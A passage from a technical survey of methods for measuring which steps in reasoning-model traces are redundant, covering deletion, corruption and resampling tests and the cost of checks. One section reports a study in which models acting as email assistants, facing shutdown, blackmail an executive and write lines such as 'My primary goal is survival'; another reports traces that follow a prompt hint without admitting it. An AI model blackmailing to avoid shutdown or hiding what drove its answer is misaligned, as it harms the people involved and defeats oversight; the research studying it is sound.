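| QwQ-32B | 38 of 1,240 (3.1%) | 3 of 2,604 (0.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7-billion-parameter version | 11 of 248 (4.4%) | 7 of 1,416 (0.5%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 76 of 856 (8.9%) | 8 of 3,744 (0.2%) |
| All four | 125 of 3,042 (4.1%) | 80 of 8,507 (0.9%) |

More than 90% of steps were individually dispensable in every case, but the differences between models are hard to explain. DeepSeek-R1 accounts for 62 of the 80 harmful deletions on MATH-500 and none of those on GSM8K, while the other three models show the opposite pattern. Zhai and colleagues suggest that each step matters less on MATH-500 because the traces are longer. DeepSeek-R1's traces are longer there too, so trace length can't be the whole explanation. Dividing the number of deletions by the average trace length suggests that each figure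 comes from about 35 to 60 traces, so a few unusual traces could have a large effect.

The prompt also included a notice that one step had been removed, which may have made the model more likely to fill the gap. Running the test with and without the notice would show whether it matters.

A more serious limitation is that the test leaves the later steps in place, including any that state the answer, so it can't show whether the model needed the deleted step to write them.

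### Comparing portions of equal length

A position test keeps the same number of steps from the beginning, middle, end, or random places in a trace, and compares how often a model answers correctly from each selection. If useful content were spread evenly, the model would do about equally well with all four. In the example, the first fifth of the steps contains only a plan, the middle fifth gives 41, and the last fifth gives 47.

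Zhai and colleagues ran this test on 120 correct MATH-500 traces per model, keeping between 5% and 95% of the steps. The last portion of the trace led to the correct answer every time for QwQ-32B, even when it contained only 5% of the steps, and at least 96% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. The first portion reached 75% to 85% accuracy only when it included at least half of the steps, and middle and random portions fell in between. The model that answered from these portions was probably GPT-4o mini, because QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 did much better from their own opening steps in the truncation test.

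Zhai and colleagues conclude that redundancy is concentrated towards the end of a trace, but that is also where the model states its answer. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), three language models labelled the steps in a set of traces by function. Conclusions made up 30% of late steps, 2% of middle steps and none of the early ones. Deductions made up 54% of middle steps and 31% of late ones. A reader given the last portion can therefore succeed by copying a result the model worked out earlier.

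The test also can't show which part of a trace to remove. If a reader can get the answer from either half, each half looks like excess while the other is present.

### Inserting errors

Corruption tests change a step instead of deleting it. If the answer changes too, the model was using that part of the text. Both this test and the truncation test go back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They wanted to know whether written reasoning reflects how a model reaches its answer, not whether it is too long.

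The researchers tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its reasoning averaged four sentences, far shorter than a modern trace. In one test, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence, and the original model rewrote the reasoning after that sentence and gave an answer. In other tests, the researchers cut the reasoning short, reworded it or replaced it with dots.

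Averaged over its possible positions, a mistake in the reasoning changed about 52% of answers to algebra word problems but only about 7% of answers to easy science questions. On a set of logic questions, mistakes changed about 31% of answers even though reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so a model's answers can depend on reasoning that hardly improves them.

Later corruption tests differ in how they treat the steps after the inserted error. Some leave those steps unchanged, so they may contradict the error. Others delete them and have the model continue from the error, so it can carry the error forward or correct it. The two versions can give opposite results about which positions matter.

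### When the stated answer decides the result

Solutions in mathematics benchmarks often end with a line such as "The answer is 24." In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found that this line can determine the outcome of a corruption test. Most of the experiments used solutions supplied with GSM8K, not traces written by the models. Garcia divided each solution into thirds and corrupted one third at a time by changing numbers and swapping operations.

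The model Qwen 2.5-3B answered 97% of questions correctly with an intact solution and 6% with none. Corrupting the first or middle third made almost no difference, but corrupting the last third reduced accuracy to 21%. The essential calculation therefore appears to happen near the end.

Garcia then removed the answer line and kept all the reasoning. Corrupting the last third now reduced accuracy only from 96% to 92%, so the drop shrank from 76 percentage points to 4. The 4-point drop was measured on 300 problems. The paper gives both 100 and 300 as the number of problems for the 76-point drop, so the two sets may not match exactly, but a mismatch wouldn't explain such a large difference.

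A second experiment, on 500 problems, kept the correct steps but put a wrong answer in the last line. Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 97% to 28%, and it gave the wrong stated answer 63% of the time. Garcia also combined correct and corrupted steps with correct and wrong answer lines, using 300 problems for each combination. Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy was:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
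|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted steps | 95% | 2% |

The answer line mattered far more than the steps, although correct steps gave some protection against a wrong line. The line's position also mattered. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came last, but only 2% when Garcia moved it to a header before the question.

The effect was much weaker in larger models. When the last line was wrong, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) followed it 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B followed it only 1% of the time. When the answer line was worded more forcefully, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer every time.

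The steps may still have been useful when a model wrote them. Corrupting a finished text tests how a model reads it, which may differ from how the model used the steps while writing. When Garcia made Qwen 2.5-3B answer early from its own solutions, it was right 2% of the time after one step and 27% after three, compared with 56% after the full solution.

The same problem may affect Zhai and colleagues' results, because their deletion and position tests left answer statements in the text. Repeating the tests with those statements removed would show how much the reader was copying. Removing only the last line of a long trace isn't enough, because the answer may appear a dozen times.

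Garcia recommends three checks before drawing conclusions from a corruption test: measuring accuracy without any reasoning, recording where the answer appears, and corrupting each part of the text separately. If removing the answer line changes which part is most sensitive to corruption, the original result reflected where the answer was.

### Why removing the answer can make little difference

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, used models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. They had one model write its reasoning, then had the same model or another one answer from that fixed text. Statements of the answer in the reasoning hardly mattered.

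Sentences that stated the answer made up 3% to 11% of the words. Removing them all didn't detectably change accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions and lowered it by about half a percentage point on a third. When Wang and Wei removed increasing amounts of text from the end, accuracy declined smoothly, without the sudden drop that would occur if all the useful information were in the conclusion.

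The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Wang and Wei removed a statement, while Garcia's strongest results came from making it false. When Garcia only removed the answer line, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy also barely changed, from 97% to 96%. A model may be able to work out the answer without the line and still follow the line when it is there. But this isn't true of every model, since Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 61% to 27% when a neutral sentence replaced the answer line.

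The type of question probably contributes as well. Wang and Wei's removal test used multiple-choice questions, so reasoning that supports one option or rules out the others can identify the answer without a final statement. On GSM8K, the model has to produce the number itself. The choice of models may also matter, because Garcia's effect almost disappeared in the largest model. Giving Wang and Wei's models a wrong answer line would help separate these explanations.

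Wang and Wei also changed the order of the reasoning text. In one of their setups, accuracy on the MMLU-Pro benchmark was 49.9% without reasoning and 84.2% with it. Shuffling the sentences reduced accuracy only to 83.5%, and shuffling all the words reduced it to 69.6%. The model could evidently use finished reasoning as a collection of facts. This doesn't show that the order was unnecessary, because the model that wrote the text may have needed the earlier sentences to produce the later ones.

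### Harder tasks depend more on the written steps

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, avoided later answer statements by deleting everything after the error. They started with correct answers that had at least three steps of reasoning, corrupted one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had the model continue. They then counted how often the final answer was wrong. For Gemma-2-9B, the results were:

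| Test | Normal accuracy | Wrong answers after an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school-level word problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU, knowledge questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder a test was for the model, the more the written steps affected its answer. But the tests also used different types of errors. The errors in GSM8K steps were wrong numbers or operations, while those in the other two tests were false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct.

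Jia and Mu therefore tried both types of error on an easy and a hard task, and both types led to wrong answers more often on the hard one. On GSM8K, the easy task, false statements led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, only slightly more often than wrong numbers did. On multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, false statements led to wrong answers 18.6% of the time and wrong numbers 64.5%.

A statistical analysis of 28,584 continuations attributed 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error. The type still matters, given the gap of 46 percentage points on multistep arithmetic, where the task consists of calculating and wrong numbers do the most damage.

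The clearest evidence comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, which all had the same question format and types of error. The rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

The 44% figure for BIG-Bench Hard, which comes from the study's automatic labels, is probably too high. Two people checked a random sample and found that errors had carried through to the answer in 24% of cases. They found 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K, so the order of the three tests stayed the same.

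In Jia and Mu's test, early errors did more damage than late ones. The rate was 33.5% for errors a quarter of the way through and 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through. An early error in this test has more later reasoning to affect. Garcia found the opposite on GSM8K because the last third of those solutions contained the answer line.

These results make it risky to estimate excess from easy questions. If a model ignores an error on GSM8K, it may not have needed that step, but the same kind of step may be essential on a harder problem. A model that still answers correctly may also have noticed the error and corrected it, which means it used the text. Ignoring and correcting were hard to tell apart. Among continuations that still ended correctly, the share labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions given to the language model that labelled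 them.

The pattern was less clear for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model tested. Errors led to wrong answers 5.1% of the time on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, although its normal accuracy was lower than Gemma's on all three. Jia and Mu attribute this to training that taught the model to check its work. The relationship with difficulty may therefore be weaker in reasoning models, the ones most often criticized for overthinking. However, Jia and Mu kept only the model's longer answers, which changed the mix of questions.

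### Scoring each step

Zhao and colleagues score each step by averaging the sizes of the necessity and sufficiency effects described earlier. They cut the trace immediately after the step, so later steps can't affect the result.

Suppose changing the numbers in step 5 of the example lowers the model's confidence in 47 from 99% to 95% when the earlier steps are intact. The necessity effect is then 0.04. Suppose also that when the earlier steps are corrupted, confidence is 70% with the original step 5 and 10% with the changed one. The sufficiency effect is then 0.60, and the score is (0.04 + 0.60)/2 = 0.32. Leave-one-out deletion would miss this step because steps 2 and 4 also give 47.

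At Zhao and colleagues' cut-off of 0.005, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps on the MATH benchmark were decorative, including some checks. When the researchers changed the earlier numbers, the model sometimes followed the altered calculation and ignored a correct check that came after it.

The score seems to reflect how much a step matters to accuracy. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH when Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps first.

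A high score shows that a step has influence, not that it is useful. The calculation ignores signs, so a step that pushes the model away from its final answer can score as high as one that supports it. An investigator looking for excess should also report the signed effects. A step that merely repeats the answer, 47, can also score high, because changing its number will affect the model's confidence. This may be part of the reason later steps had higher scores on average.

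### Two opposite errors

A useful step can look idle when the trace restates its content elsewhere. Duplicate branches cause the same problem in programs, but duplicates in a trace are harder to find because the wording may differ. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports much more near-verbatim repetition in segments that its method scored as unimportant. That fits the idea that repetition is excess, but the score alone doesn't show whether an investigator can remove every copy or must keep one.

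Deleting all the steps that state the same result avoids this problem. In the example, the investigator would delete steps 2, 4 and 5 together. If the model then answers incorrectly, it needs at least one of them, and restoring them one at a time shows which are enough. If it still answers 47, it can probably do the calculation without them.

An unnatural edit can cause the opposite error and make an idle step look useful. Garcia first replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." With this text at the end, Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 out of 100 answers, and its accuracy was 6%. Corrupting the last third of the solution raised accuracy to 16%, probably because it disrupted the misleading text. With a more neutral replacement, accuracy without corruption was 27%. An investigator who saw only the 6% result might have concluded that the answer line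 was essential to nearly every correct answer.

Dots can also distort the result. Lanham and colleagues found that long rows of them slightly reduced accuracy on some tasks, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole trace with just three dots, citing evidence that measurements are more reliable when the filler isn't repeated.

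Inserted errors carry a similar risk because they add false information. Suppose an investigator changes step 5 so that the listing gives 46, and the model then answers 46. This shows that the false check affected the answer, but it doesn't show that the model needed the true one. If deleting step 5 leaves the answer at 47, the model uses the step when it is present but can reach the same answer without it.

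An investigator can measure the effect of editing itself by adding irrelevant sentences to some traces, then corrupting or replacing those sentences in the same way as the real steps. If these edits change 2% of answers, a similar rate for real steps is no evidence that the steps matter. The investigator can also reword a step without changing its meaning. Lanham and colleagues found that accuracy stayed about the same when a model answered from reworded reasoning, so a large drop after a different edit is unlikely to come from the rewording alone.

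## Resampling a trace to measure what a step contributes

Resampling cuts a trace at a step and has the model write the rest again many times. If the answers are the same with and without the step, the step may have contributed little. Deletion and corruption tests, by contrast, make the model answer from a text it might never have written.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can lead to different traces and answers. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used ten questions that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved between 25% and 75% of the time. One correct trace for such a question is weak evidence of how reliably its steps lead to the answer. Fixing the opening of the trace narrows the distribution of possible traces and answers. We can measure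 what a step contributes by how this distribution changes when we add the step to the opening.

### The procedure

Bogdan and colleagues treat each sentence as a step, as do Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*. To test a sentence, they:

1. Keep the question and all the text before the sentence.
2. Have the model continue from there 100 times, so that it writes its own replacement for the sentence and everything after it. These are the runs without the sentence.
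3. Have the model continue 100 times from the same text with the original sentence included. These are the runs with the sentence.
4. Discard any run without the sentence in which the replacement means much the same as the original.
5. Compare the final answers in the two groups.

The fourth stage matters because a model often writes nearly the same sentence again. The researchers compare meanings with an embedding model, which turns sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. A replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original is below the median for the whole dataset.

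The importance of a sentence S is then

importance(S) = D[p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A)]

Here A is the answer in the runs with S, A′ is the answer in the runs without it, T is the replacement sentence, and T ≉ S means that T and S differ in meaning. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. It is the sum, over all answers, of each answer's probability without S times the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the answer's probability with S.

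In the invented five-step trace, the correct answer is 47 and step 3 introduces 41 as an alternative. Suppose 60 of the 100 runs with step 3 end with 47 and the rest end with 41. Of the 100 runs without step 3, 95 end with 47. Ten of those 100 introduce the same alternative in other words, and six of the ten end with 47. Discarding the ten leaves 90 runs, of which 89 (98.9%) end with 47. The importance of step 3 is then 0.989 × ln(0.989/0.60) + 0.011 × ln(0.011/0.40), or about 0.45. Keeping the ten runs would lower it to 0.33.

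Step 3 gets a high divergence score even though it made the correct answer less likely. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by subtracting the chosen answer's probability before the step from its probability after the step. This difference is called the step's advantage, and for step 3 it is 60% − 95%, or −35 percentage points. The paper also notes that the divergence can rise when probability moves from one irrelevant answer to another.

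### Which sentences matter in mathematics

Bogdan and colleagues took one correct and one incorrect trace for each of their ten questions. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function. The analysis stopped at the point where more than 98% of runs gave the same answer.

| Type of sentence | Share of sentences | Importance under resampling |
|---|---|---|
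| Planning | 15.5% | High |
| Expressing doubt or backtracking | 14.0% | High |
| Restating the problem | 2.4% | Moderate to high |
| Calculating | 32.7% | Lower |
| Recalling facts | 20.1% | Lower |
| Stating the final answer | 0.7% | Lowest |

Sentences that checked earlier work also scored low. Planning and doubt sentences likewise scored higher than calculation and recall sentences with an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama.

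When the researchers instead made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations scored highest. The results differ because a plan largely determines the calculations that follow it. Once the trace contains a plan to convert a number to decimal, the model does the conversion in almost every run, so no single line of arithmetic changes the outcome much.

One question asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counts four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The share of correct runs falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model starts converting the number to decimal. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 gives an accuracy of zero because the model hasn't done the conversion yet, so a truncation test would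 miss that sentence's contribution.

This ranking would make a poor rule for cutting text. A low score for a calculation often means that the model would have done that step anyway, and the ranking varies. For a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, Du and colleagues found that calculations and expressions of doubt were the steps most likely to matter in correct responses. They used different questions and counted steps with a large effect instead of averaging a divergence, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

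Sentences of the same type can also differ greatly in how much they change the probability of the final answer. In one geometry trace, a sentence about a possible error in the problem setup didn't change it. A later sentence about a possible error in the coordinates of point A led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

### Content that comes back

Removing a sentence doesn't keep its content out of the trace. If the model states the same plan three sentences later, the runs without the sentence contain the plan after all, and the comparison understates its effect. Macar and colleagues therefore define a corrected measure:

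importance++(S) = D[p(A′ | T_j ≉ S for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)]

S is the sentence at position i, and T_j is the regenerated sentence at position j. A run now counts only if no T_j after the cut is similar to S.

Such runs can be rare, so the researchers search for them. They remove the sentence, regenerate the rest of the trace and find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the match is close enough, they cut the trace at that sentence and regenerate again. The number of rounds the content survives is its resilience.

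They applied both measures to a scenario where a model, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. For each of four models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 continuations per sentence. Under the basic formula, all sentence types looked about equally important. Under the corrected one, planning sentences stood out as more important, while statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. These statements were also the easiest to eliminate, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds.

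Resilience helps distinguish unnecessary content from content that can appear elsewhere in the trace. If a step has little effect under the basic formula but a large one under the corrected formula, the model needs its content somewhere, and deleting this occurrence would only move it. If both effects are small and resilience is low, the step is a better candidate for removal. If both effects are small but resilience is high, the model probably keeps returning to something that doesn't change its answer, as some models do when they repeatedly check a simple sum. Cutting one occurrence would then barely shorten the trace, because the model would write another.

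The corrected measure doesn't suit steps that state the answer, such as step 2 of the example. Runs without a similar step will mostly fail to reach 47, so the score is large almost by definition.

### Edits the model would make itself

Resampling can also supply the replacement text for an edit. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new sentence at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Their off-policy edits inserted handwritten sentences, sentences from other models' traces, or sentences the same model wrote in other contexts. For on-policy edits, they resampled from the chosen point and picked sentences that expressed the intended meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern.

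In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, off-policy edits had almost no effect on the rate of the behaviour. Regenerated sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar whether the researchers edited the five most important positions in each trace or random ones.

An investigator who inserts a handwritten sentence and sees no change could therefore wrongly conclude that the model ignores its trace. But the comparison doesn't show that authorship causes the difference. A typical handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a regenerated one could respond to the idea just before it. Handwritten sentences tailored to each trace might have had more effect.

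An appendix repeats the comparison on problems from the MATH benchmark, with a different pattern. These figures describe what the model did in the text immediately after the insertion:

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: change of plan | MATH: no effect | MATH: change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Regenerated | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

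In mathematics, the model ignored regenerated sentences more often than handwritten ones, although regenerated sentences had a slightly stronger effect on average (3.84 versus 3.49 on a scale of 0 to 5). Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. The near-zero effect of handwritten edits may therefore not hold for mathematical traces, which most measurements of overthinking use.

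A change in the next few words also predicts the outcome poorly. Handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan in 64.7% of the blackmail cases but hardly changed how often the model blackmailed anyone.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an answer appears in about half of the runs. With 100 runs in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100), or about 7 percentage points. A difference must be at least about 14 points to be two standard errors from zero.

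Detecting a 3-point effect by the same rule requires a standard error of 1.5 points, which takes 2 × 0.25/0.015², or about 2,200 runs in each group. Even then, random variation would push a true 3-point effect below the threshold about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 4,400 runs per group.

Filtering by meaning makes the estimate less precise. If only ten of the 100 runs without a sentence replace it with one that has a different meaning, the standard error rises to 17 points. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their measure becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten such runs. The problem is worst for calculations, because the model tends to write the same ones again.

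The divergence is also unreliable at small sample sizes. It can't be negative, so random differences only push it up, and a small positive score can be entirely noise. For example, two groups of 100 runs drawn from the same 50–50 distribution have an average divergence of about 0.01, which is larger than the 0.002 produced by a true difference between 50% and 53%.

Long traces also produce many false alarms. If 144 sentences do nothing and the investigator tests each at the usual 5% level, about seven will appear to matter. Du and colleagues ran 50 continuations from each step, split them in half and tested each step separately on one half. Only 10% to 36% of the flagged steps were flagged again when tested on the other half.

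### Why a small effect doesn't show that a step is idle

Even with unlimited runs, resampling could give a necessary step a score of zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model evaluating a long logical expression. The answer depends on the value of every part, but when the model continues from an earlier point, it will work out any values that are missing. Writing down one of those values therefore doesn't change the probability of a correct answer.

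Checks present the same difficulty. If the investigator removes a check and regenerates, the model will often check its work again, so runs with and without the original check both benefit from checking. To measure how much checking helps, the investigator has to compare runs that contain a check with runs that don't, and include traces in which the model had made an error.

A step also can't add much when the model is already likely to reach the correct answer. If 98% of runs resampled from just before a step reach that answer, the step can raise the rate by at most 2 points. In 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses in thinking mode, the model was more likely than not to answer correctly from every point, compared with 24% with thinking mode off. Bogdan and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing questions the model often got wrong. On easy questions, where overthinking is worst, nearly every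 step will score close to zero, so the investigator still won't know which steps could be cut.

Small contributions can add up. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and selected 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the prompt, supplied progressively longer openings of each trace, and ran 100 continuations from each point. The share of runs that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. If twenty steps each raise that share by 2 percentage points, they raise it by 40 in total, but detecting one step's effect at two standard errors would take 5,000 runs from before the step and 5,000 from after it. Detecting the combined effect of all twenty takes far fewer.

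A step can change the length of a trace without changing its answer. Bogdan and colleagues also measured how sentences change the chance of particular later sentences. In one trace, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the chance of each of five later doubts and checks by 25 to 32 percentage points. To find excess, an investigator should therefore record each run's token count as well as its answer. A short sentence that lengthens the trace by 300 tokens on average without changing the answers is a likely source of excess.

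### Cost and access to the trace

The runs with one sentence also serve as the runs without the next, so a full analysis needs one set of runs per sentence. Each continuation is on average about half as long as the trace. For a trace of 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, 100 runs per sentence use about 30 million tokens, which cost about $300 at $10 per million. With 2,200 runs per sentence, the analysis uses about 670 million tokens and costs about $6,700. A trace twice as long has twice as many sentences and continuations twice as long, so it costs four times as much to analyze. Measuring resilience requires more rounds of resampling. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to offline analysis than to monitoring a model in use.

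The investigator also needs the exact text of the trace and a way to make the model continue from the middle of it, with the same sampling settings. A summary is not enough, because the model didn't generate its next sentence from the summary. Bogdan, Macar, Du and their colleagues all used models with public weights, which meet these conditions. If a developer hides the trace, outsiders can use only scores based on accuracy and token counts.

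The model that wrote the trace should also write the continuations. Du and colleagues caution that the chance of success from a given opening may not transfer between models, and Zhai and colleagues' results with GPT-4o mini as the reader showed how large the difference between models can be.

### Cheaper estimates

Du and colleagues reduce the number of runs needed by pooling neighbouring steps. They assume that the probability of the answer stays level for a stretch of the trace and then jumps, and use a statistical method to find the jumps. With 50 runs per step, a level stretch of 25 steps provides 1,250 runs. A step counts as consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that it changed the answer's probability by more than 10 percentage points, and if the method can locate the jump at that step alone. Of the steps selected on half of the runs, 97% to 99% held up on the other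 half.

The method labelled only about 2% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off as consequential, and the share was even lower in thinking mode. The other 98% may still contribute. In simulations where every step changed the answer's probability by 5 points, the method labelled a step consequential in only 0.22% of traces. When the probability rose steadily over five steps, it wrongly credited the rise to a single step in 81% of cases.

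Pooling similar sentences from many traces gives an average effect for a kind of sentence. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job applicants. For each version of a résumé, they generated 500 traces and ran one continuation from each sentence. They then grouped the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters by meaning. Among the most influential sentences, the effects on the chance of an interview ranged from −5.9 to +7.5 points. An average can't show what one step contributed to one trace, but it could help estimate whether a recurring kind of step, such as a second check, usually helps enough to justify the extra tokens.

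A smaller model can also write the continuations. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) trains one to imitate the original model and weights each continuation to correct for the difference between the two models. The resulting scores are mainly for ranking alternative steps after the same opening, so they don't reliably measure the size of a step's effect.

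Some methods save runs by repeatedly halving a trace to find where it went wrong. This works only if the chance of success drops once and stays low. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) casts doubt on that assumption, since about a third of ambiguous openings still had success rates between 0.3 and 0.6 after eight attempts.

Predicting a step's importance from the text alone would take the least compute, but it has worked poorly. Du and colleagues trained models to identify consequential steps and examined the 0.5% of steps that each model rated highest. Of these, 55% to 60% were consequential in incorrect responses, but only 8% to 16% were in correct responses, which matter more for finding excess. Noise in the labels limited the achievable figure for correct responses to about 72%.

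A model's internal activations may be more informative. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that small classifiers trained on them can identify important sentences with a tiny fraction of the computation that resampling takes. Using such a classifier requires access to the model's internals, and training it still requires resampling enough traces to provide the labels.

A quick estimate can also be consistent without being right. *FOCUS* (2026), which shortens the stored context of AI agents, compares a quick estimate of each passage's usefulness with one based on divergence. The quick estimate settled after about ten runs, while the other needed roughly 100 times as many. According to the paper, settling quickly doesn't show that the two agree. An investigator who uses a quick estimate should therefore run full resampling on a random selection of steps, including some with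 low estimates.

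## Separating gains from test-time compute from excess length

Resampling measures how much one step contributed to one trace. It doesn't show whether a model's habit of writing long traces is worthwhile, because text that changes nothing in most traces can still raise accuracy over many questions. An investigator who overlooks this will mistake a useful habit for excess. Long traces are also often less accurate because the question was hard or the model went wrong early, which can make length look harmful when it isn't.

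### Checks that usually find nothing

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and then checks each answer, which takes 1,000 extra tokens per question:

| | Right after the check | Wrong after the check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 840 | 10 | 850 |
| Wrong at first | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

In 840 of the 900 responses that end correctly (93%), the check only confirmed an answer that was already right. Outcome efficiency and the truncation test would count the check as excess in all 840. Yet checking corrected 60 wrong answers and made 10 right answers wrong, which raised accuracy by 5 percentage points and reduced the number of errors by a third. The checks used a million tokens in total, or 20,000 for each additional correct answer.

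The 93% is close to the share of more than 92% from which Chen and colleagues concluded that later solutions add little accuracy, but a share that high still leaves room for a sizeable gain. DeepSeek-R1 got 96.4% of MATH-500 right. If its first solution was right in exactly 92% of the responses that contained a correct one, first solutions were right on at least 88.7% of all questions, and later solutions could have added up to 7.7 points by correcting about two thirds of the first solutions' errors.

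A direct measurement has to count repaired and spoiled answers. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) defines both as shares of all responses, which gives 6% and 1% in the example. Dividing by the number of first answers of each kind gives a repair rate of 60/150, or 40%, and a spoiling rate of 10/850, or 1.2%. These rates show how the gain depends on the questions:

gain = e × r − (1 − e) × s

Here e is the share of first answers that are wrong, r is the repair rate and s is the spoiling rate. At the rates in the example, the gain is zero when 2.9% of first answers are wrong. On an easier set where 1% are wrong, the same checking would lower accuracy by about 0.8 points. Both r and s probably change with difficulty too, so an investigator should measure them on the questions of interest.

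Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, compared first and final answers in 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models. The responses came from five mathematics benchmarks, and a language model located every candidate answer. More than 90% of the passages between one candidate and the next left the answer unchanged. Their averages for five of the models give these costs:

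| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Tokens after the first answer | Tokens per additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 7-billion-parameter version | 61.5% | 64.4% | 894 | 31,000 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 1,005 | 32,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 3,305 | 94,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 3,114 | 208,000 |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 6,477 | 216,000 |

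Both gpt-oss-20b and Magistral-Small gained about 3 points from a similar starting accuracy, but Magistral-Small used more than six times as many tokens. This is good evidence that some of its later text was excess, even though the text as a whole improved accuracy.

The averages don't show the differences between benchmarks. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 92.2% to 97.4% after the first answer, which removed two thirds of its errors. On the harder AIME 2024 questions, it wrote more after the first answer (3,676 tokens against 2,345), but accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 82.1%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The fact that checks on easy questions usually confirm the first answer is therefore a poor reason to cut those checks first.

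Human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of the candidate answers. Some of the rest may be intermediate results that the extractor mistook for first answers, which would understate first-answer accuracy and overstate the gain. But when Kang and colleagues ended Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first candidate, token use fell by 30% and accuracy fell by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points in the table.

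Checking can help more when first answers are often wrong. *AhaPro* (2026) tested models on rebus puzzles, in which pictures or symbols stand for words. Qwen 3.8 Max started with 101 right answers and 101 wrong ones. It then corrected 23 wrong answers and changed 6 right ones to wrong, a net gain of 8.4 percentage points. Even here, the later reasoning did not change the answer in 81% of the responses that ended correctly. Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected only 3 of 99 wrong answers and had no net gain when one correction between closely related forms of an answer was excluded.

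Text that only confirms an answer can also be useful as training data. Kang and colleagues trained two conventional models on traces cut after the first candidate answer, and on traces cut after the sixth. With the same number of training tokens, the longer traces raised accuracy by 4.05 points more than the shorter ones, even though the repetition was of little use in the original traces. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points.

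### Long traces and hard questions

Hard questions produce longer traces and more errors. Combining questions of different difficulty can therefore make length look harmful even if longer responses are better on every kind of question, as in this invented example:

| | Short responses right | Long responses right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 810 of 900 (90%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Hard questions | 30 of 100 (30%) | 450 of 900 (50%) |
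| All questions | 840 of 1,000 (84%) | 545 of 1,000 (54.5%) |

Long responses do better than short ones on both easy and hard questions, but they look much worse overall because nine out of ten of them answer hard questions.

Zhai and colleagues sorted each model's 450 responses to MATH-500 by length and divided them into ten equal groups:

| Model | Highest accuracy in any group | Accuracy in the longest group | Mean length of the longest group |
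|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3% | 44.4% | 4,525 words |
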